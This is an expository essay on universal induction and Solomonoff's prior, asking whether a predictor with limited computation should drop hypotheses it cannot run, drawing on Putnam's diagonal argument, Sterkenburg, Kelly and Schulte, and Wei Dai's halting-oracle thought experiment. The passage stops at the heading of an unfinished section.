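# Should a predictor prefer hypotheses it can compute with? Limited computation and the width of a simplicity prior

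## How universal induction weighs hypotheses, and why it cannot be run

Universal induction is a mathematical theory of how a predictor that starts with no knowledge of its surroundings could forecast the next item in a stream of data. The predictor considers every explanation that a computer program can express, gives more weight to shorter programs, and adjusts the weights as data come in. Ray Solomonoff sketched the theory in a 1960 technical report and developed it in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964). The theory has very strong guarantees, but no computer can carry it out. Every real predictor has limited time and memory, so it is an open question whether such a predictor should keep reserving weight for explanations it could never work through.

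Part of the idea came up at the Dartmouth conference of 1956. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, recount that John McCarthy, one of the organisers, thought any mathematical problem could take the form "given a machine and a desired output, find an input that produces it". Solomonoff offered a problem that did not seem to fit, which was to predict how a sequence continues, given its start. McCarthy wondered whether, if one saw a machine print the start and then carry on, its continuation would be a reasonable guess. The discussion stopped there, without a rule for the case where many machines print the same start and then continue differently.

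### Predicting a sequence of bits

Suppose the data arrive as a string of bits. The predictor has seen 0101010101 and must state a probability for the next bit. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that any problem of inductive inference, including classification and regression, can be recast as sequence prediction.

A hypothesis here is a program that either outputs the observations or assigns probabilities to them. Suppose a predictor has just three. The first alternates 0 and 1 forever. The second alternates for ten bits and then prints only 1s. The third treats each bit as the toss of a fair coin. Before seeing any data, the predictor gives them starting weights of, say, 1/4, 1/64 and 47/64. The second gets less weight than the first because its description is longer, since it must include the number ten and a second rule.

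Bayes's rule then multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data. Both alternating hypotheses gave the ten bits probability 1, and the coin gave them 1/1024. After rescaling, the first hypothesis holds about 93.9% of the weight, the second 5.9% and the coin 0.3%. The predictor's forecast is the weighted average of the three hypotheses' forecasts, called a mixture, and it puts the probability of a 0 next at 94%. The first two hypotheses fitted the data equally well, so their ratio is still the 16 to 1 of the starting weights, and the predictor favours the first only because of the prior.

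In symbols, let h(x) be the probability that hypothesis h gives to a sequence beginning with the string x, and let w(h) be its starting weight. The mixture ξ gives x the probability

ξ(x) = Σ w(h) · h(x), summed over all hypotheses h.

The usual score for comparing predictors in this literature is log loss. A predictor that gave probability p to the bit that occurred loses log2(1/p) bits. It loses nothing if it was certain of the right bit, 1 bit if it split its probability evenly, and 10 bits if it gave the right bit a probability of about one in a thousand. Because successive probabilities multiply, the losses add, and the mixture's total loss on x is log2(1/ξ(x)). Its regret relative to a given hypothesis is this total minus the hypothesis's total loss.

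The central guarantee of the theory now takes two lines. A sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them, so for every hypothesis h and every string x

ξ(x) ≥ w(h) · h(x), and therefore log2(1/ξ(x)) ≤ log2(1/h(x)) + log2(1/w(h)).

The regret against h never exceeds log2(1/w(h)), however long the sequence runs. In the example, the mixture loses about 1.91 bits over the ten observations and the first hypothesis loses none, which is within the 2-bit bound for a weight of 1/4. The bound doesn't depend on where the data came from, so it holds even for sequences that none of the hypotheses generated, although in that case low regret may only mean doing about as well as a poor hypothesis.

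### Weights from description length

One can pick weights for three hypotheses by hand, but Solomonoff wanted weights for all programs at once, and he based them on program length. Rathmanner and Hutter illustrate description length with two thousand-digit numbers. One is a thousand 9s, which a one-line program can print. The other is random, and any program that prints it must contain more or less the whole number. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it on a fixed universal machine, which can simulate any other machine once it has read a description of it. The measure is named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, who arrived at the idea independently a few years after Solomonoff.

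The standard method gives each program of n bits the weight 2^(−n) and admits only a prefix-free set of programs, in which no program is the beginning of another. The strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 form such a set, and their weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 add up to 1. If every string were admitted, the total weight would be infinite, because there are 2^n strings of n bits and each length would therefore contribute a weight of 1. Solomonoff's 1960 report avoided this problem with an ad hoc damping factor.

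Under Kraft's inequality, the weights of a prefix-free set of programs never add up to more than 1. A program p of length |p| has weight 2^(−|p|), which is the chance that an endless run of fair coin tosses begins with p. Since no program in the set is the beginning of another, a run can begin with at most one of them, so the chances cannot total more than 1.

Making programs prefix-free lengthens them only slightly. Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* describes one encoding that puts the program's length before the program, and before that a run of 1s that indicates how many bits the length takes up. For a 100-bit program, this preamble is 13 bits.

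The Solomonoff prior M uses the coin tosses directly. Let a universal machine read random bits from left to right and write output that it can never erase. M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. Equivalently,

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), where the sum is over the programs p that make the machine print x but would not print it if their last bit were removed.

The predicted probability that a 1 follows x is M(x1)/M(x). M favours short programs even though the coin is fair, because random tosses produce a given 20-bit program about a thousand times as often as a given 30-bit one. M also adds up all the programs that lead to the same output, so, as Lang points out, a hypothesis can get weight from exponentially many longer programs as well as from its shortest one.

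M is also a mixture. Up to a constant factor, it equals the weighted average of all hypotheses whose probabilities an algorithm can approach from below, with weight 2^(−K(h)) on each hypothesis h. Some programs print x and then never print anything more, so M(x0) and M(x1) may add up to less than M(x). A function that allows this shortfall is called a semimeasure.

### How much the guarantee promises

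The regret bound for M depends on program length. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) shows that if an n-bit program makes the universal machine simulate another machine, then M gives every string at least 2^(−n) times the probability that the other machine gives it, so M's extra log loss is at most n bits. M's total log loss therefore exceeds that of a 100-bit hypothesis by at most about 100 bits over all time, which averages to a ten-thousandth of a bit per prediction over a million predictions.

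For a program that prints one definite sequence, the bound also limits the number of mistakes. When a predictor guesses the likelier bit and is wrong, it had given the true bit a probability of at most one half, so it incurs at least 1 bit of log loss. If its total loss is at most 100 bits, it can make at most 100 mistakes. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) derives a looser limit, about 1.4 mistakes per bit of program, from a more general theorem on expected prediction errors.

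M also learns to predict random sources. In 1978 Solomonoff proved that if the data come from a computable probability distribution, the squared gaps between M's probabilities and the true ones have a finite expected sum, roughly K · ln 2 up to a constant, where K is the complexity of that distribution. Gács and Vitányi give an example: a sequence whose even-numbered bits are the binary digits of π and whose odd-numbered bits are random. M's forecasts approach one half on the random bits and near-certainty on the digits of π, even though the predictor is never told that the sequence has two parts. Unlike the regret bound, this result requires that the source be among the hypotheses, a condition called realizability.

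All these figures depend on the choice of universal machine. If one machine can run another's programs after reading an interpreter of c bits, every program grows by at most c bits in the move, and the bounds shift by at most c whatever the data. For well-behaved pairs of machines c is small, but for others it can be large. Rathmanner and Hutter note that for any string, some universal machine gives it a complexity of 1, and Young notes that a bad enough choice of machine makes the error bounds arbitrarily large. The usual reply is to require a "natural" machine, meaning one with a short interpreter on an agreed reference machine. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that no such agreement exists and that choosing the most natural reference would be circular. They regard this as a philosophical problem with little practical effect, which seems fair for long sequences. But if a predictor can only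 ever try short programs, a constant of 50 bits may determine whether it tries a hypothesis at all.

### Why no algorithm computes M

To compute M(x) exactly, a predictor would have to determine whether each program ever prints x. Some programs print x quickly, some print it only after a very long time, and some run forever without printing it. A program that has printed nothing after a billion steps could be in either of the last two groups, and Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no algorithm can sort all such cases correctly.

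Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, describe the obvious procedure for approximating M(x), which is to run all programs in parallel and add 2^(−|p|) to a running total each time a program p finishes printing x. The total never falls and never exceeds M(x), and it gets as close to M(x) as one likes if one waits long enough, which is what "approximation from below" means. However, the procedure never gives an upper limit on the weight still missing.

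Predictions are even harder to approximate, because each is a ratio of two such totals. Suppose the search has so far found a 20-bit program that continues x with a 0 and a 25-bit program that continues it with a 1. The next bit is then forecast to be a 0 with probability 97%. Later, a 15-bit program that has been running from the start prints x followed by a 1. Its weight is 32 times that of the 20-bit program, so the forecast flips to 97% for a 1. Leike and Hutter prove that no algorithm can approximate M's conditional probabilities even from below. They are only "limit computable": an algorithm can keep issuing provisional answers that eventually settle on the right value, but with no sign of when they have done so. No algorithm can compute M exactly either, by a diagonal argument of the kind that the philosopher Hilary Putnam used.

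Solomonoff thought this uncomputability was benign, reasoning that more computation always improves the estimate of M(x). But Gács and Vitányi think it is fair to criticize the formula for belonging to a different category from the sources it predicts, since the sources are all computable and the formula is not.

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, studied how much of M's guarantee carries over to a predictor close to M. Their motivation was the idea that language models trained on log loss approximate a mixture of this sort. They measured closeness by η, the approximate predictor's expected extra log loss on data drawn from the mixture. Averaged over sources in proportion to their prior weight, the added error is small, of order η. For a single source of weight w, however, the excess cumulative squared error can be of order η/w, and they proved that no better bound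 is possible for M.

The construction uses a string to which the mixture gives a tiny probability q. Whenever that string has come up, the approximate predictor gives even odds for each of the next N bits. This adds at most qN bits to the average loss, because the string almost never comes up. If the true source does produce it, all N of those forecasts are worthless. With η at a hundredth of a bit and a source of weight 2^(−100), η/w is about 10^28 bits. The long hypotheses therefore lose their protection, even when the approximation looks excellent on average.

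### A prior that ignores running time

Even if someone supplied a list of all the programs that ever print x, M would still weight each program by its length alone. A 50-bit program that needs 2^200 steps (about 1.6 × 10^60) to produce its next bit has a weight of 2^(−50), the same as a 50-bit program that needs a thousand steps. A computer performing 10^18 steps a second would need about 5 × 10^34 years to produce that one bit.

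The regret bound is also the same for both programs. M loses at most 50 bits against either, because M by definition includes the output of both. A physical predictor can run the fast program and mix in its forecasts. It gets no forecast from the slow program, so any weight it reserves for that program has no effect on its predictions. Unlike M, the speed priors that came later give less weight to programs that take long to run.

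## The argument for dropping hypotheses that cannot be used

Solomonoff's prior already excludes hypotheses whose probabilities no algorithm can approach from below. *Efficient Induction*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, asks why we shouldn't also exclude programs that are too slow to run.

The post considers two reasons for leaving out uncomputable hypotheses. The first is that physics looks computable, and the post takes the Church-Turing thesis to mean that a prior needs only computable hypotheses. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) states the thesis as the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every effective computation, and versions about fundamental physics are modern extensions of it. In *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016), the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg sees little ground for turning a notion about what people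 can calculate into a constraint on nature, and finds no support for doing so in decades of debate. The post isn't confident in this reason either, and admits that the computability of the universe merely feels obvious.

The other reason is about the predictor, and it leads further than the post's readers might expect. Step by step, it runs like this:

1. A predictor whose own reasoning is computable can get a forecast from a hypothesis only by computing it.
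2. A hypothesis that supplies no forecast makes no difference to the probabilities that the predictor states.
3. A predictor loses nothing by ignoring a hypothesis that makes no difference.
4. No computation yields the forecasts of an uncomputable hypothesis, so the predictor may ignore it.
5. A computable hypothesis that is too slow for the predictor's budget yields no forecast in time either, so the predictor may ignore that one too.

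The step from uncomputable to slow hypotheses looks sound. If the lack of a forecast justifies ignoring an uncomputable hypothesis, it should also justify ignoring a slow one, because it shouldn't matter why the forecast is lacking. However, a faster computer may make a slow hypothesis usable, while no computer can do that for an uncomputable one.

### What a cutoff leaves open

The argument yields a cutoff on running time. A predictor with a trillion steps per forecast can use a program that takes 999 billion steps but not one that takes 1,001 billion. The argument's five steps give no reason to assign the 999-billion-step program less weight than one that finishes in ten steps. When programs share a budget, slow ones leave less computation for the others, which is a reason to run them later but has no bearing on whether they are true.

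*Efficient Induction* objects to the cutoff because it amounts to a cap on the size of the universe. If a hypothesis simulates a universe of 10^30 cells one cell at a time, each tick takes at least 10^30 steps, so a predictor limited to 10^20 steps must drop it, whatever the universe's laws. The predictor may keep a universe of 10^19 cells with the same laws, even though the two descriptions differ only in one number and an observer in the middle might see no difference for a very long time. This is absurd as a statement of belief, because the predictor would be certain that the universe is small before observing anything. No later observation could correct it, because Bayes's rule multiplies weights and a weight of zero stays zero. The post therefore argues for a gradual penalty on computation and sketches one for hypotheses in the form of circuits.

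It also concedes that the argument gives no reason to favour short hypotheses among the usable ones. The only support it can offer is that favouring short hypotheses has worked well so far for screening physical theories.

Sterkenburg shows why Solomonoff's own theory doesn't fill this gap. Some writers present the theory as a justification of Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer simple hypotheses. Solomonoff's predictors favour data that compress well, and they provably converge on the truth in what the literature calls "essentially every case", so a preference for simplicity seems to lead to the truth. Sterkenburg's objection relies on a theorem that Wood, Sunehag and Hutter published in 2013. They proved that the Solomonoff predictors for all possible universal machines are exactly the Bayesian mixtures whose weights are effective and are positive for every effective hypothesis,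 where "effective" means that an algorithm can approach the values from below.

These mixtures don't all favour the same hypotheses, since the weights depend on the choice of machine. They do all assume that some effective process generates the data, and "essentially every case" means every case in which that assumption holds. Any Bayesian mixture over a countable list of hypotheses converges when the true source is on the list, whatever positive weights it started with. The proof therefore relies on the assumption that the source is effective and doesn't require a preference for simple hypotheses.

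After a cutoff, the regret bound still depends on a hypothesis's weight, whether or not that weight comes from its length. A cutoff even removes the weak bias against long programs that every prior over an infinite list must have. At most a thousand hypotheses can have a weight of a thousandth or more, so the weights along an infinite list must eventually shrink. But a predictor with a finite budget can read only finitely many programs, and it can consistently give them all equal weight, so giving short programs more weight needs a separate argument.

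### Belief and use

The cap on the universe raises a more basic objection. A prior is the probability the predictor assigns to each hypothesis before seeing the data, and the amount of computation a hypothesis requires is not evidence about what produced the data. *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction*, a post about adapting the theory to real agents, says that leaving out long programs for lack of time "isn't really a Bayesian restriction", since nobody knows that the true program is among those that remain.

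Dropping a hypothesis because it is too slow can make a predictor overconfident. Suppose two programs of equal length have both reproduced the first thousand bits of a sequence. Program A is fast and forecasts a 0 next. Program B printed its first thousand bits quickly but needs a century for the next one. A predictor that drops B and rescales the weights will forecast a 0 with certainty, even though the data favour neither program and it should be no more than half sure of A. If it instead keeps B's half of the weight and treats the missing forecast as a coin toss, the probability of a 0 is 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 1/2, or 75%. If a 1 comes next, this predictor has a log loss of 2 bits, while the one that dropped B has an infinite log loss because it gave a 1 zero probability.

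An unusable hypothesis can therefore make a difference to the forecast. B's weight did so here, but only because the predictor replaced B with a coin toss. "Follow B for as long as time allows, then toss a coin" is itself a usable hypothesis, and it is barely longer than B, so it can have nearly all the weight that B would have had. The predictor can safely leave B out if the mixture includes this substitute, but transferring B's weight to A just because A is fast would not be safe.

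The usual reply to the objection separates the question of how probable a hypothesis is from the question of which hypothesis to calculate with. Engineers multiply very large matrices with Strassen's algorithm because it needs fewer multiplications than the schoolbook method, and nobody infers that it is a truer account of matrix multiplication. They design bridges with Newtonian mechanics, though they know relativity is more accurate, because the errors are too small to matter. The statistician I. J. Good used the term "type II rationality" for maximising expected utility after allowing for the time and effort of thinking. On this view, time and memory affect what the predictor chooses to compute but not its probabilities.

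A hypothesis that a predictor cannot calculate with takes up memory and may never affect a forecast. If the predictor's budget never changes, the case for deleting such hypotheses is fairly good, provided that the stand-ins stay. If the budget grows, however, a hypothesis that was once unusable can become the best one available. Suppose a predictor can spend 10^12 steps on a forecast and has recorded 1,000 bits that look random to it, so that its best hypothesis is a fair coin. It has also stored a 40-bit program that needs 10^14 steps and still has its starting weight of 2^(−40). Then a new computer multiplies the budget by a thousand. The predictor runs the program over the old record and finds that it reproduces all 1,000 bits. The coin gave that record a probability of 2^(−1000), so the program overtakes it by a factor of about 2^960. If the predictor had set the program's weight to zero,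 no amount of data could have raised it.

### Theories with predictions that no algorithm can derive

The argument also assumes that a predictor must compute a hypothesis's forecasts to get anything out of it. *Computability and Physical Theories* (Geroch and Hartle, 2018) describes a hypothetical theory for which this is not quite true. The theory predicts that some measurement will yield a number K, which is defined using a list of all computer programs together with their inputs. The nth entry contributes 3^(−n) to K if it eventually halts, and nothing if it runs forever. An algorithm that could compute K to any desired accuracy would also determine which programs halt, so no such algorithm exists.

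Physicists could test this theory in a laboratory. To compare a reading with K to within a hundredth, they only have to find out whether the first few programs halt, and with some ingenuity they may well succeed. For greater accuracy they must find out whether more programs halt, and some of those will require new ideas. Geroch and Hartle conclude that one can test the theory to arbitrary accuracy, but not by a mechanical procedure. They suggest that physicists could accept such a theory much as mathematicians have accepted unsolvable problems. They think quantum gravity may already be an example, since some formulations contain numbers that may be measurable but not computable.

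Their conclusion is hard to reconcile with the working assumption in *Efficient Induction* that human thought is computable. If thought is computable, the physicists' ingenuity must fail at some level of accuracy, because otherwise their combined work would amount to an algorithm for K. Still, no experiment needs more than a limited number of decimal places, and the theory gives real forecasts up to the point where ingenuity fails, so an uncomputable hypothesis can be partly usable.

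It can also be hard to tell whether a set of predictions is computable. Geroch and Hartle alter the uncomputable sum so that each program that halts contributes 3^(−n) divided by the number of steps it takes. The new sum is computable, even though no algorithm can work out the running times in general. A program that hasn't halted after 1,000 steps can add almost nothing, so running the first ten programs for 1,000 steps each gives a result within a hundredth of the total. A predictor that considered only the obvious method of calculation would have discarded a usable set of predictions. A predictor should therefore drop only the hypotheses it cannot use by any method it has found so far.

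Kelly and Schulte (1995) prove a stronger result in *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions*. They show that a computer does not have to derive each of a theory's predictions and compare it with the data to refute the theory with certainty. In their terms, a computer refutes a theory with certainty if, however the data turn out, it eventually rejects the theory when the theory is false and never rejects it when the theory is true.

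A computer can test a theory even when it cannot derive all of the theory's predictions. For example, a theory might state that observation n will be the number of steps that program n takes to halt, or 0 if program n never halts. Deriving all these predictions would require solving the halting problem, which no computer can do. But if observation n is 523, the computer can run program n and check that it halts at step 523. If the observation is 0, the computer can keep program n running in the background and reject the theory if the program ever halts. The computer will eventually find any observation that contradicts the theory. Kelly and Schulte use a result of Hilbert and Bernays on arithmetical truth to construct a theory whose predictions are much harder to compute. No machine can work them out even by making guesses and revising them indefinitely, yet a computer can refute the theory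 with certainty if it is false.

They also note that some computable methods of this kind are more reliable than even a highly idealised Bayesian agent can be, and ask whether Bayesian method helps or hinders the search for truth. The halting example suggests that the problem lies in how a Bayesian updates. The update depends on the probability the hypothesis gave to the data, but when the observation is 0, no finite computation can establish that the hypothesis predicted it.

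This result helps a predictor that reads bits less, because it needs observations that can be arbitrarily large numbers. Kelly and Schulte prove that if only finitely many observations are possible at each moment, a theory that fixes every observation and that a computer can refute with certainty has computable predictions. To find the tenth bit, the computer can list all strings of 11 bits, then of 12, then of 13, and strike out those that the test rejects. Eventually all the remaining strings have the correct tenth bit. The halting example fails in this setting. Suppose each step count arrives as a run of that many 0s followed by a 1. If program n never halts and the 0s never end, the theory is false, but the computer can never rule out that the program will halt later.

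The theorem therefore does not help defend uncomputable hypotheses about bits, at least those that fix every bit. For slow hypotheses, the distinction between testing and deriving still matters, because the search through all continuations can take exponentially long and many predictions take far less computation to check than to produce. For example, each block of data might consist of a 2,000-bit product of two large primes followed by the smaller prime. No one knows a fast way to factor such numbers on an ordinary computer, but one division confirms a factor once it has appeared. A predictor could confirm this hypothesis block after block, and raise its weight each time, without ever obtaining the factor in advance. It would become almost certain of a hypothesis that it cannot fully use, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that belief should extend only to what one can compute with.

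### A black box that solves the halting problem

Perhaps the most vivid case for keeping unusable hypotheses is in *is induction unformalizable?* (2005), by the computer engineer Wei Dai. Dai imagines that an alien civilization offers to sell Earth black boxes that answer one question an hour about whether a given program halts. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can think of and find no errors. Many people are ready to believe the boxes work. But the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud uses a prior like Solomonoff's, which assigns such a device probability zero, so it attributes the sample's record to chance.

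Dai took this to show that ordinary induction goes beyond the formal theory. A richer prior has the same problem. A prior built on machines that contain a halting oracle (a device that answers every halting question correctly) gives probability zero to a box that solves the halting problem for those machines. A prior based on descriptions in set theory excludes a device that decides every set-theoretic statement. Dai (2009) later extended the problem to any probability distribution P in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*. The phrase "the first object to which P assigns less than some absurdly small probability" is a short description of that object, so a truly universal prior ought to give the object a fair amount of weight, but P by construction does not.

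Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, replied that Solomonoff's prior doesn't require the universe to be computable. It is meant to forecast as well as any computable method, including those of people who reason about uncomputable things. Dai agreed that a human, if computable, could not beat it at prediction.

Suppose the scientists submit the first million programs in numerical order and the box correctly answers whether each one halts. A short program can reproduce all the answers if it contains the number of them that halt. It runs all the programs in parallel until that many have halted, and the rest must be the ones that never halt. This program needs 20 bits for the count, at most 20 more for the number one million, and a fixed number of bits for the instructions. M's total log loss on the million answers cannot exceed the program's length, whereas giving each answer a probability of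 one half would lose a million bits. So M forecasts the box's answers almost perfectly even though it gives no weight to an oracle. The fraud-protection AI in the story is wrong about what its prior implies, because pure chance is a terrible explanation by M's standards.

Nobody could run the program that does so well, because some of the million programs may halt only after more steps than any computer will ever take. A predictor that drops slow hypotheses therefore cannot forecast the box as M does, but keeping them would not have let it do so either. It can instead adopt a usable substitute: the box's answer to each hard question looks like a coin toss, and whatever anyone later observes will agree with that answer. If the box has answered "never halts", the predictor will expect that program, when run at another laboratory, to keep going for as long as anyone watches. The predictor can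 then make practically every forecast that a believer in the oracle could state. The believer also holds that the box is right about cases that nobody will ever be able to check, and the substitute makes no claim about those.

Two further exchanges in the thread limit how much one can claim for the prior. Dai describes an environment that simulates M and always outputs the bit to which M assigns the lower probability, so M guesses wrong every time. The rule "always guess 0" is right whenever M guesses 1, and its lead over M grows without limit. Yudkowsky answered that the guarantee concerns log loss. M's regret against a fair coin stays bounded even here, so M's probabilities must approach one half, and its guesses are wrong by ever smaller margins. That seems right, but it means that ignoring uncomputable sources, though harmless under log loss, can lead to many more wrong guesses when only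 the number of correct guesses counts.

Dai's other example is a bet. The busy beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any halting machine with n states can take, and no algorithm computes BB(n) for every n. Suppose someone believes that the next bit will be a 0 with probability 1/BB(100), and a correct guess of 0 pays BB(101). She cannot write out the probability or the payoff, but she knows that the payoff is large enough to make the bet worthwhile. The example is contrived and depends on unbounded payoffs. But it shows that someone can use a belief to make a decision without getting a numerical forecast from it, a possibility that the argument from usability leaves out.

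### The version that survives

Sterkenburg ends with a proposal that justifies the argument much better. Effectiveness is implausible as an assumption about nature, but it is a natural restriction on our own methods, since any prediction method people could design must be effective. The hypotheses in the mixture then represent competing ways of predicting, and their weights need not express beliefs about how the world works. Solomonoff's predictor becomes an ideal predictor, in the sense that it does about as well as every competitor. But Abram Demski, another participant in the 2009 thread, observed that other uncomputable distributions also match every computable predictor.

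Sterkenburg is writing about effectiveness rather than speed, but the same reading works for a computing budget. The competitors are then the methods that someone with the same time and memory could follow. A predictor that mixes them has the usual regret bound against each one, and loses nothing by leaving out methods that nobody with that budget could follow. The bound holds even if the universe is enormous, is uncomputable, or takes far more steps to simulate than the predictor has.

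In this form, the argument justifies leaving unusable hypotheses out of the calculation, but not calling them false or improbable. A scientist who wants to know how large the universe is should therefore not rely on the weights of such a mixture. The predictor should also be ready to readmit a hypothesis when a faster computer or a better algorithm makes it usable. A more serious limitation is that the bound compares the mixture with one competitor at a time. Each of a billion programs may fit within the computing budget when run alone, but the bound helps the predictor only if the predictor can run the whole mixture.

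## Why a computable predictor cannot cover every computable hypothesis

A faster computer could run a larger mixture but would not fully solve the problem. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable predictor, even with unlimited time and memory, does well on every sequence that a computer program can generate.

Putnam was arguing against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to define how strongly evidence confirms a statement. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, describes two conditions that Putnam imposed on any such definition. It should eventually give the right predictions on any computable pattern, because scientists' actual methods would find the pattern in the end. A computer should also be able to calculate its values, since otherwise it would be "of no use to anybody". Putnam proved that no definition of Carnap's kind can meet both conditions, and told listeners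 of Radio Free Europe that this ruled out a "cleverest possible" learning machine. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, notes that Solomonoff similarly wanted a system of induction at least as good as any other that anyone might propose.

### Building the sequence

We can use any predictor that a computer can run to build a sequence one bit at a time. Before each bit, we run the predictor on the bits so far. We then write down the bit it gave the lower probability, or 0 if the two probabilities are equal.

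One example is a predictor that follows Laplace's rule of succession. After n bits, of which k were 1s, it gives probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) that the next bit is 1. Its first five steps are as follows.

| Bits so far | Probability of a 1 | Next bit | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1.58 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 | 1.32 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

The sequence is 010101, repeating forever, which is one of the simplest possible patterns. The predictor misses it because Laplace's rule only counts the 1s and does not use their order.

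Given any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence by running the predictor and always choosing the bit it considers less likely, with a fixed choice for ties. The predictor never gives the next bit a probability above one half, so its log loss is at least 1 bit at every step and at least n bits after n steps. (If the predictor's probabilities aren't exact fractions, the program may be unable to recognise a tie. It can compare close approximations instead, which keeps the minimum loss per step as close to 1 bit as one likes.) The program is itself a computable hypothesis with no log loss on this sequence, so the predictor's regret against it grows without limit.

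A mixture that gave this program a starting weight w could never lose more than log2(1/w) bits on the sequence. So every computable mixture gives zero weight to at least one computable hypothesis. Wei Dai's environment applies the same construction to M by always outputting the bit to which M gives the lower probability. But no program can compute that environment, so it isn't one of the hypotheses that M is guaranteed to match.

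Adding the missing sequence to the list of hypotheses does not solve the problem, because the new predictor has a defeating sequence of its own. Suppose the new predictor gives half its weight to Laplace's rule and half to the alternating sequence. It gives an initial 0 a probability of 3/4, so its defeating sequence begins with a 1, which refutes the alternating hypothesis. Only Laplace's rule remains, and the full defeating sequence begins 10010101. If this sequence is added too, the enlarged predictor will have yet another defeating sequence.

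### The argument with a time limit

Putnam's conditions do not involve running time, but his construction also works for a predictor with limited computation. Suppose a predictor takes at most T steps per forecast. A program can generate a sequence that defeats it by running the predictor once for each bit, comparing two probabilities, and recording the result, which takes T steps plus a small overhead, say 20 steps. A predictor with a million steps per forecast therefore fails on some sequence that a program can produce at 1,000,020 steps per bit.

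If the budget rises to two million steps, the predictor can include that program among its hypotheses, but it fails on another sequence that takes 2,000,020 steps per bit to generate. Complexity theorists use a similar construction to prove the time hierarchy theorem, which says that computers given enough extra time can solve problems they could not solve before.

The defeating program must contain the predictor, so it is slightly longer and slightly slower than the predictor. This matters when a predictor only has to cover the hypotheses below a certain length and running time, meaning that its regret against each of them stays bounded. Take all programs of up to 100 bits that need at most T steps per bit, and suppose the defeating program is 40 bits longer than the predictor and takes 20 more steps per bit. If the predictor is at most 60 bits long and takes at most T − 20 steps per bit,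 its defeating program is in the class. So a predictor that covers the whole class must either be longer than 60 bits or take more than T − 20 steps per bit.

The mixture of all the programs in the class meets this requirement by being slow. Its description can be as short as "run every program of up to 100 bits for T steps", but it has to run about 2^101 programs. A longer predictor might be faster, for example because it stores results that were computed before the first forecast.

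### What a mixture costs

A mixture of N hypotheses that take T steps each needs about N times T steps for every forecast, plus a few steps per hypothesis to update the weights and add up the forecasts. For a million hypotheses that take a thousand steps each, that is about a billion steps. A predictor limited to a thousand steps per forecast could run any one of these hypotheses, but not two. Parallel processors would shorten the wait without reducing the number of steps. The predictor can save steps by dropping hypotheses that the data have refuted, but it has to run them first to find out which ones to drop.

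Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Philip Dawid's remark that a combination of forecasting methods is "in great generality" more complicated than the methods it combines. The defeating sequence shows why a mixture usually can't be one of its own members. Suppose the million hypotheses have equal weights and each predicts one definite sequence. At each step, at least half of the remaining hypotheses predict the bit that the mixture favours. The defeating sequence continues with the other bit, which refutes those hypotheses, so all million are refuted after at most 20 bits.

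Running the hypotheses one by one takes N times T steps, but some mixtures need far less computation. Laplace's rule is one example. It gives exactly the forecasts of a predictor that spreads its weight evenly over coins of every possible bias, from those that always land on 0 to those that always land on 1. Although there are infinitely many possible biases, the forecast takes only two additions and a division, because the sum reduces to a formula. This works because the hypotheses differ in a single number. Arbitrary programs have no such common structure, and nobody knows a comparable shortcut for them.

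The amount of computation the mixture needs weakens the best version of the argument for usable hypotheses, in which the mixture matches every method that someone with the same limit on computation could follow. Without a shortcut, the mixture exceeds that limit, so nobody with that limit could use it.

### Completeness or computability

Solomonoff's theory has the same difficulty, with computability in place of a budget. There are only countably many computable probability distributions, so a mixture can give each of them some weight. Such a mixture was one of Solomonoff's proposals in 1964. It does about as well as any computable predictor, but by Putnam's argument it is not computable. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) explains that no algorithm can even list the hypotheses in the mixture. The list would have to leave out every program that at some point stops producing forecasts,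 and no algorithm can identify all of those.

M avoids this problem by admitting such programs. An algorithm can list this wider class of hypotheses, which includes M itself. But Leike and Hutter showed that no algorithm can approach M's forecasts from below, and Sterkenburg proves this more simply by adapting Putnam's construction.

Suppose an algorithm could compute the predictions of M, a predictor that learns every computable sequence. We could then build a sequence by writing 1s until the algorithm finds that M gives the next 1 a probability above one half. This must happen eventually, because M learns the sequence that consists only of 1s. We then write a 0 and repeat the process forever. The resulting sequence is computable, so M should learn it too. But it contains infinitely many 0s, and M gave each of them a probability below one half, so the algorithm cannot exist.

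Solomonoff accepted that a computable predictor cannot be complete, meaning able to discover any computable regularity. He chose completeness, and wrote in 1997 that his incomputable prior could still serve as "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems". A related conflict arises when assigning probabilities to sentences instead of sequences. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) found that several natural ways of doing this for a language that includes arithmetic give uncomputable probabilities.

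Sterkenburg doubts that M should be the standard. His 2016 paper suggested that M is the ideal among all prediction methods people could design, but his later work concludes that it isn't. To make a forecast before the next bit arrives, a person using M has to stop the approximation at some point. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's sequence defeats it. Without such a rule, the person isn't following a method that a computer could carry out.

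Sterkenburg also argues that the advice to "approximate M" is nearly empty. For any computable predictor, there is a universal machine on which that predictor is the only program to run within a given time limit, so every computable predictor approximates some version of M. This is less of a problem for someone who commits to a machine and a time limit before seeing any data, because that is a definite choice and can turn out badly. But the choice needs a justification, and Sterkenburg suspects that any justification would amount to an argument for favouring some hypotheses over others, which the theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

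### Neth's dilemma

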